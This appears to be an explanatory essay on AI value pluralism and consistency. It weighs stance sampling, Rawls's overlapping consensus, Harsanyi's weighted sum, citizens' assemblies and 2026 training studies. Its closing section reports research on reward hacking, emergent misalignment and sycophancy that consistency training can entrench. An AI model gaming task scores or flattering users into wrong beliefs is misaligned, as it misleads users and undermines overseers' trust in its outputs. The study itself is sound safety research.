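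Both a committed assistant and one that samples its stance for each query can affect opinion in worrying ways. Suppose a million people ask about compulsory voting, 60% of them already favour it, and one in ten of those who hear the view opposite to their own adopts it. A committed assistant that always says "yes" changes the minds of 40,000 opponents, raising support from 60% to 64%. A per-query sampler that says "yes" 60% of the time persuades 24,000 people in each direction. Support stays at 60%, but 48,000 people have changed their minds because of a random draw.

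If advice is this persuasive, sampling has an advantage because it doesn't change the overall balance of opinion, though it influences slightly more people. An assistant that presented both sides would also be less likely to push the whole public in one direction, and the advice each user got wouldn't depend on chance.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users can see the inconsistency. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants then answered questions about the content and rated the assistant's ability.

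Disagreement between the passages lowered people's ratings of the assistant's capability by about 0.16 standard deviations, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. It also raised comprehension scores by about 0.13 standard deviations, and some participants said the conflict had made them stop and think. The comprehension gain appeared with two passages but not clearly with three, perhaps because three were too much to read carefully.

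The researchers also counted how many people abandoned their own answer for the assistant's. Where three passages disagreed, they treated the majority's answer as the assistant's:

| What participants read | Participants who began with a different answer | Switched to the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 42 | 40 (95%) |
| Three passages that disagreed | 54 | 38 (70%) |

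Nineteen people began with the correct answer and read only incorrect passages. All but one switched to the wrong answer. This may overstate how many were convinced, because the final question asked about the content of the passages.

Someone who asks a per-query sampler a question once sees only one answer, like the people who read one passage, so she has no conflicting answer to make her careful. In this experiment, the benefit came from seeing the conflicting answers together, which favours Overton responses and second-order answers over sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest showing two answers when a model's accuracy is not very high.

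If a user does notice that a sampler has changed its stance, she may misunderstand why. Some participants thought the assistant had become confused or had retrieved the wrong information. Conflicting answers to a factual question are a good reason to trust a system less, since at least one must be wrong. But a change of stance on compulsory voting might mean only that the system has drawn its answer from the other 40% of the public. A user who didn't know this could easily conclude that the system was broken, and telling her about the draw would correct that mistake.

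Lee and colleagues used one factual question and a single session, and they did not compare an assistant that samples its stances with one that keeps them. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of these or to a third assistant that reports how opinion divides. After several conversations, the researchers could ask people to predict the assistant's next answer and measure how far they followed its advice. They would also need to vary whether people knew about the sampling, since a user who trusts a sampler only because she doesn't know how it works has no good reason to trust it.

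## Does consistency require one reconciled value set?

A system that draws a new stance for every question can contradict itself, waste its principals' money and leave the people who rely on it guessing. It is tempting to conclude that developers must give an AI system one reconciled value set, with no conflicts left to settle. The full argument for this runs as follows:

1. A system that draws a new stance for each query behaves inconsistently.
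2. A system that people rely on should behave consistently.
3. Only a system with a reconciled value set behaves consistently.
4. Therefore, a system that people rely on should have a reconciled value set.

Premise 3 is false. Suppose the agent in the benefits office follows the caseworkers' compromise of paying doubtful claims at once and checking the documents within a month. It treats all applicants alike, and anyone who knows the rule can predict its actions. Yet the caseworkers have never settled whether helping honest applicants quickly matters more than preventing fraud.

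A defender of the argument can reply that the rule settles this conflict in practice. If one doubtful claim in ten is false and each false claim costs £500 that the office can't recover, paying at once makes sense only if sparing nine honest applicants a month's delay is worth at least £500, or about £56 each. The agent therefore acts as if it had put a price on delay. But any price above £56 supports the same rule, so a caseworker who would choose £60 and one who would choose £600 can both support it without anyone having to decide between the two figures.

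When values conflict, a system may have to choose among several policies, none of which can be changed to serve one value better without serving another worse. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the system can choose only by giving the values implicit weights, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or asking a human about every decision, which is impractical on a large scale.

An arbitrary choice can work well if it is public and lasting. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side. The paper's argument also counts against a reconciled value set. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some conflicts between values can't be resolved without sacrificing something important, and that no correct ranking of the values exists. If Berlin was right, a developer who writes down a complete ranking has made many arbitrary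 choices in advance.

### Procedures, rules and reticence

A fixed public procedure can make an agent consistent. For example, a panel of caseworkers could vote each January on disputed readings of the rules, and the agent could apply the results to every claim that year. Applicants could look up how it would treat them, and the outvoted caseworkers could try again the next January. List and Pettit showed that separate majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, so the panel would have to vote on whole sets of readings.

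Rules of conduct can do the same. An assistant can tell the truth, protect users' private information and treat identical requests alike without a theory of why these things matter. General rules still leave hard cases, and *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies an idea from legal theory to them: decided cases gradually fill in what a rule means. Suppose the office's rule is to pay early when delay would cause hardship. It might decide that an eviction next week counts as hardship and a late phone bill does not. Caseworkers can then judge where new cases fall between these two, even if they disagree about why hardship matters. The paper suggests using language models to generate such cases for public discussion, but this still needs testing.

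The rules can also depend on a system's job. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a proposal to align AI systems with the standards that suit their social roles. A maths tutor should often hold back an answer that a calculator should give immediately. Each can be consistent in its own role without anyone having to decide whether learning generally matters more than speed.

Finally, a system that only answers questions can consistently decline to take sides, as Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants on contested political questions. This requires some fixed values, such as honesty and even-handedness, but not a settled view on compulsory voting.

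### Agreement without shared foundations

These designs need people to agree on a procedure or set of rules even though they disagree about much else. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls explained how this might be possible. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes his starting assumption that free institutions normally lead reasonable people to incompatible "comprehensive doctrines", general views of life such as a religion or a moral philosophy. Rawls asked what conception of justice could support a stable society of people who remain deeply divided in this way.

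Rawls proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because faith professed under threat is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Neither has to accept the other's reason. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. He also thought citizens arguing about fundamental political matters should use reasons that others can accept without sharing the speaker's whole doctrine.

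The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized" for a more modest kind of agreement, in which people agree on a rule or decision without settling the theory behind it. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) notes the similarity to Rawls's overlapping consensus and suggests that such agreements could help people worried about AI's near-term effects cooperate with those worried about its long-term effects.

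To see the limits of such agreement, suppose a woman facing eviction claims £200 in housing benefit without proof of her rent. She can't get proof because her landlord has disappeared, and checking the claim would cost the office £300. Three caseworkers all want to pay her. One thinks the office should pay anyone in urgent need. Another thinks it should pay whenever a check would cost more than the claim. The third thinks it should pay whenever an applicant can't get a document.

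The next applicant is also in urgent need, but a check would cost £20 and he could get the document by asking for it. Now only the first caseworker wants to pay. Each of the three conditions (urgent need, a costly check and an unobtainable document) can hold or not, which makes eight kinds of case. The caseworkers agree in only two of them, when all three conditions hold and when none does.

An agent trained on cases where everyone agreed would therefore have little guidance in the other six. The caseworkers could partly fix this by agreeing on how to handle split cases, such as by referring them to a supervisor. But if the agent has to decide alone, someone must choose between the caseworkers' reasons or find a way to combine them.

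Rawls's consensus has similar limits. People who all accept equal political rights can still disagree about whether voting should be a duty. Rawls also looked for agreement only among reasonable doctrines, so, as with Overton pluralism, someone has to decide which doctrines are reasonable.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

A well-known theorem seems to rule out any fair way to combine preferences. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into a ranking for society. He showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

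- If everyone prefers A to B, society does too.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person dictates the result.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites impossibility results of this kind as an obstacle to setting an AI's values democratically. It also claims, citing separate work, that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with many stakeholders. Arrow's theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it covers only rules that use people's rankings and ignore how gains and losses compare between people.

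In 1955, John Harsanyi reached a more positive result from different assumptions. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. Society's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

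W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A case with two people shows why. A coin toss decides between two outcomes, one worth 10 to the first person and 0 to the second, the other worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The toss is worth 5 to each on average, so both are indifferent between it and an outcome that gives each of them 5 for certain. Society must then be indifferent too. Society must also value the toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the outcome (5, 5) must be worth exactly halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The same holds for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum has this property. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, and later writers supplied sound ones.

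*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that the theorem allows the weights to be chosen arbitrarily. Suppose 60% of people favour compulsory voting and would each gain 1 from it, and the other 40% would each lose 2. With equal weights, the gain averaged over everyone is 0.6 and the loss is 0.8, so society should reject it. If a developer gives each opponent less than three quarters of a supporter's weight, society should adopt it.

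The weights are hard to separate from the units. If we double all the numbers that describe one person's preferences, her choices stay the same, but her influence on the sum doubles. Her choices alone can't show that she cares twice as much as someone else. A developer could put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but then someone with a mild preference would count as much as someone whose livelihood was at stake. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding further conditions, so anyone who doubts the weights has to examine those conditions too.

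*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the theorem requires people to have the same beliefs. Suppose two parties consider a trial of compulsory voting. Each is 90% sure that the trial will help it and hurt its rival, and thinks there is a 10% chance of the reverse. Each values being helped at 10 and being hurt at −10, and the trial costs each of them 1. Both expect to gain 7 (9 − 1 − 1), so both want the trial. But if we use the same probability for both parties and weight them equally, their gains and losses cancel out, whatever that probability is. Only the costs remain, so the sum is −2 and the trial is rejected even though both parties want it.

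### What a sum owes the losers

Under Harsanyi's rule, whoever sets the weights and scales decides how much each side counts. The losers can demand that the calculation include their interests, but the rule gives them no compensation and no turn at winning. Delegates in a moral parliament could at least ask for something in return. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists decades of debate about the ethical meaning of Harsanyi's theorem and its treatment of inequality, including Diamond's objection that a fair chance can matter in itself.

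Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing rules for society without knowing who they would be, but as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains, they reached very different conclusions. Rawls thought the worst-off were owed more. Suppose one arrangement gives 90 people a welfare of 10 and the other ten people a welfare of 1, while another gives all 100 people 8. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone expects 9.1 from the unequal arrangement and 8 from the equal one, so Harsanyi would choose the unequal one. Rawls would choose the equal one because its worst-off people get 8 rather than 1.

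Rawls's rule can leave everyone except the worst-off much worse off. It would reject an arrangement that gave 99 people 100 and one person 7.9 in favor of any alternative with a higher minimum, because only the minimum counts. Rawls intended the rule for society's basic institutions, after equal liberties were in place, and not for every decision an official makes. A developer who wants to reconcile values by asking what people would choose without knowing their own position must first decide how much risk those people would accept.

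### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls also described a way to reconcile values without arithmetic. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, summarises it as adjusting considered judgments, general principles and background theories to fit each other. The result is called reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a caseworker thinks the office should enforce every deadline strictly, because exceptions invite favouritism. She is also sure it would be wrong to refuse a woman who missed a deadline because she was in hospital. She could give up that judgment, but she amends the principle instead, so that it excuses delays an applicant couldn't avoid. Then she realises it would also excuse a man who waited until the last afternoon and missed his bus. If that seems too lenient, she revises it again. She might also relax the rule further if she found evidence that exceptions hardly ever lead to favouritism.

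Someone using reflective equilibrium still has to choose whose judgments to start from and which to give up when they clash, even though the method has no numerical weights. A caseworker who cares mainly about fraud might follow the same steps and end with different principles. The method can therefore reconcile one person's values without reconciling a population's. Unlike Harsanyi's sum, it gives the losing side an explanation of why their judgment was given up and a chance to reply with a counterexample.

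Neuman suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, finding inconsistent judgments and proposing counterexamples. But he warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which a model offers a polished reconciliation while the disagreement remains. For example, a model might recommend a small fine for not voting and call it common ground, even though half the public want a large fine and the other half think any fine is unjust.

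Neuman also stresses that popularity doesn't make a policy just, since a population might strongly support discrimination. He regards people's preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, which leaves open how much weight to give them when they seem prejudiced. Reflective equilibrium allows this kind of correction, because people can give up a judgment they can't defend.

### Public deliberation

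A developer could ask members of the public to reconcile their differing values. In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. They can change each other's minds and look for a position that most of them accept.

The organisers still have a good deal of control. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) lists bias and manipulation in the choice of citizens and topics among the challenges for such assemblies, and notes that consensus may be impossible or undesirable. If members can't agree, they usually have to vote, and the majority decides. The minority is owed at least a fair hearing and an honest record of its objections. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* finds in Berlin, Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Williams a similar commitment to keeping real conflicts of value visible in deliberation. An assistant that follows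 an assembly's decision could do this by telling users when the assembly was divided.

*Positive Alignment* describes several recent initiatives as the clearest existing ways for public deliberation to shape a model's behaviour. But it says they need to go beyond ranking risks and have people also discuss which human abilities models should strengthen and which ideas of well-being should guide trade-offs. It also says that communities with different ideas of a good life should have real authorship of the models that serve them.

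Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found only one attempt to involve the public in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and it included only US citizens. They also describe the Global AI Dialogues, where participants in different countries broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants meant that it should give good-quality answers, while Japanese and German participants meant that it should personalise teaching. A developer who recorded only the word "accessible" would have missed this disagreement.

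### A simulated citizens' assembly

*Utility Engineering* reports an experiment in giving a model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to play six Americans. They took details such as age, occupation, income and state from census records, and randomly assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans. Each citizen then chose between two outcomes, such as a new national carbon tax and a 10% fall in global poverty. The citizens didn't discuss the questions with each other, although discussion is the main purpose of a real assembly.

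The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,200 questions to match the share of votes for each outcome. On 2,550 other questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political bias also fell visibly. The test questions paired outcomes from the same pool of 373, so they don't show how the model would handle a very different kind of choice.

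The experiment shows that developers can move a model's preferences towards those of a chosen group. It doesn't show that the group's preferences were reconciled, because the training target for each question was the vote split among its own six citizens. Six votes can also misrepresent a population. If the population splits 60/40, six people picked at random will tie 28% of the time and favour the smaller side 18% of the time. The researchers also didn't ask whether real people trusted the retrained model more.

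### Would divided groups trust the same character?

Even a carefully reconciled character might not win the trust of people who disagree with each other. Whether it would is an empirical question, and most of the available evidence is indirect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI. The answers came from PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, in which participants described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. The researchers coded whether each person asked for a trait, asked for its opposite or gave a mixed answer:

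| Trait | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting people from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only trait that more than a quarter of participants requested, at 49%. The other 51% may still care about truth, since participants wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind, and nobody asked for an untruthful AI. Very few people rejected politeness or safety. The results therefore give some support for a modest shared character, though people were much more divided about how human an AI should seem and how far it should restrict content.

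Participants also used the same words to mean different things. Some wanted facts backed by experts, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. If an assistant rejects a fringe theory because nearly all experts do, people who judge truth by expert agreement will probably trust it more, while people who think experts suppress unwelcome facts will probably trust it less.

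Twenty-two times as many people rejected influence as requested it, which gives reticence some support. But among participants who complained about bias, some objected to a white, male, Eurocentric view and others to a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups could ask for neutrality and then find the same answer biased.

These figures are approximate. Two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and all the participants were English-speaking online workers. The study also measured what people asked for, so to find out whether a character is widely trusted, researchers would need to give the same assistant to groups with opposing views and compare how much each group came to rely on it.

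### Training on values that fit together

Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when developers make a model's values or answers more coherent. They use the word in different ways.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained 64 versions of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, each on six values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. To measure the coherence of each set, they compared the model's internal activity when it processed responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. The difference gave each value a direction, and a set was coherent if its six directions were similar.

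The researchers then inserted text that went against the trained values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values in its next response. Models with more coherent value sets did this more often. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.43, so coherence accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the rankings (0.43²). When the researchers measured coherence from written descriptions of the values, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant, so values that look coherent in writing may not produce a robust model.

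Values can be similar without anyone having reconciled them. Six versions of honesty would probably score higher than a set that includes both honesty and kindness, even if the developer had carefully explained what to do when those two conflict. Similar values may also be more robust because training on each reinforces the others. All the values came from the same constitution, so the result doesn't show whether good values are more robust than bad ones, and a coherent set of cruel values might resist correction just as well.

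In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested coherence within a single group's opinions. To get a model to answer as a particular group would, such as Democrats or people in Turkey, they put examples of that group's answers in the prompt. One set of examples used the group's real majority answers. For another, software used a language model to search for the answers that best predicted each other, without human labels.

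The inferred answers were individually less accurate than the real ones, but they worked about as well as examples. On questions from US opinion surveys, the model predicted the group's answers 81.9% of the time with inferred examples and 81.0% with real ones. On international surveys, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. The researchers also changed some of the inferred answers at random to make a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. With this set, the model's accuracy was about eight percentage points lower on both groups of surveys.

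This is good evidence that a coherent outlook helps a model predict answers it hasn't seen, as Ajayi and colleagues would expect. But each outlook belonged to a single group, so the study supports steerable systems and whole-outlook sampling at least as much as it supports one reconciled set for everyone. Results improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for political independents, who are a more varied group. They didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil. A coherent picture of a group may be inaccurate if its members don't think alike or if the model knows little about them.

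### When consistency reinforces a fault

Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree, for example when it is asked the same question several times or in different formats. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave open models specific faults on purpose, then applied consistency training and checked whether the faults became more or less common.

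One fault was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to bad behaviour in general. The third was sycophancy, which the researchers tested by having users give wrong answers to maths problems and ask whether they were right. The table also shows the results for activation consistency training, a method that makes the model's internal activity similar when it reads a neutral question and a version that tempts it to misbehave:

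| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common, all methods | Same, activation method only | Average change with activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% | −55 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | −17 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% | +19 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each fault was beforehand. Reward hacking took many forms, so asking for agreement tended to disrupt it. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, which made them easy to reinforce. The models' average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests also rose from 0.003 to 0.113.

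The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points on average in versions that had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed in those already trained as assistants. The faults were artificial, and the largest models had only one run per condition. Africa and Mani recommend reducing faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards.

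A simplified case shows how the same pressure could affect a contested stance. Suppose a model supports compulsory voting in 60% of its answers. A developer repeatedly samples three answers, takes the majority of each three, and trains the model until its single answers support compulsory voting as often as the majority answers did. The share rises to 64.8% (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). After five rounds of this training, it is about 97%. The model now gives nearly everyone the same answer, though neither the developer nor the public has considered whether that answer is right. If the model had started at 40%, the same training would have reduced its support to about 3%.
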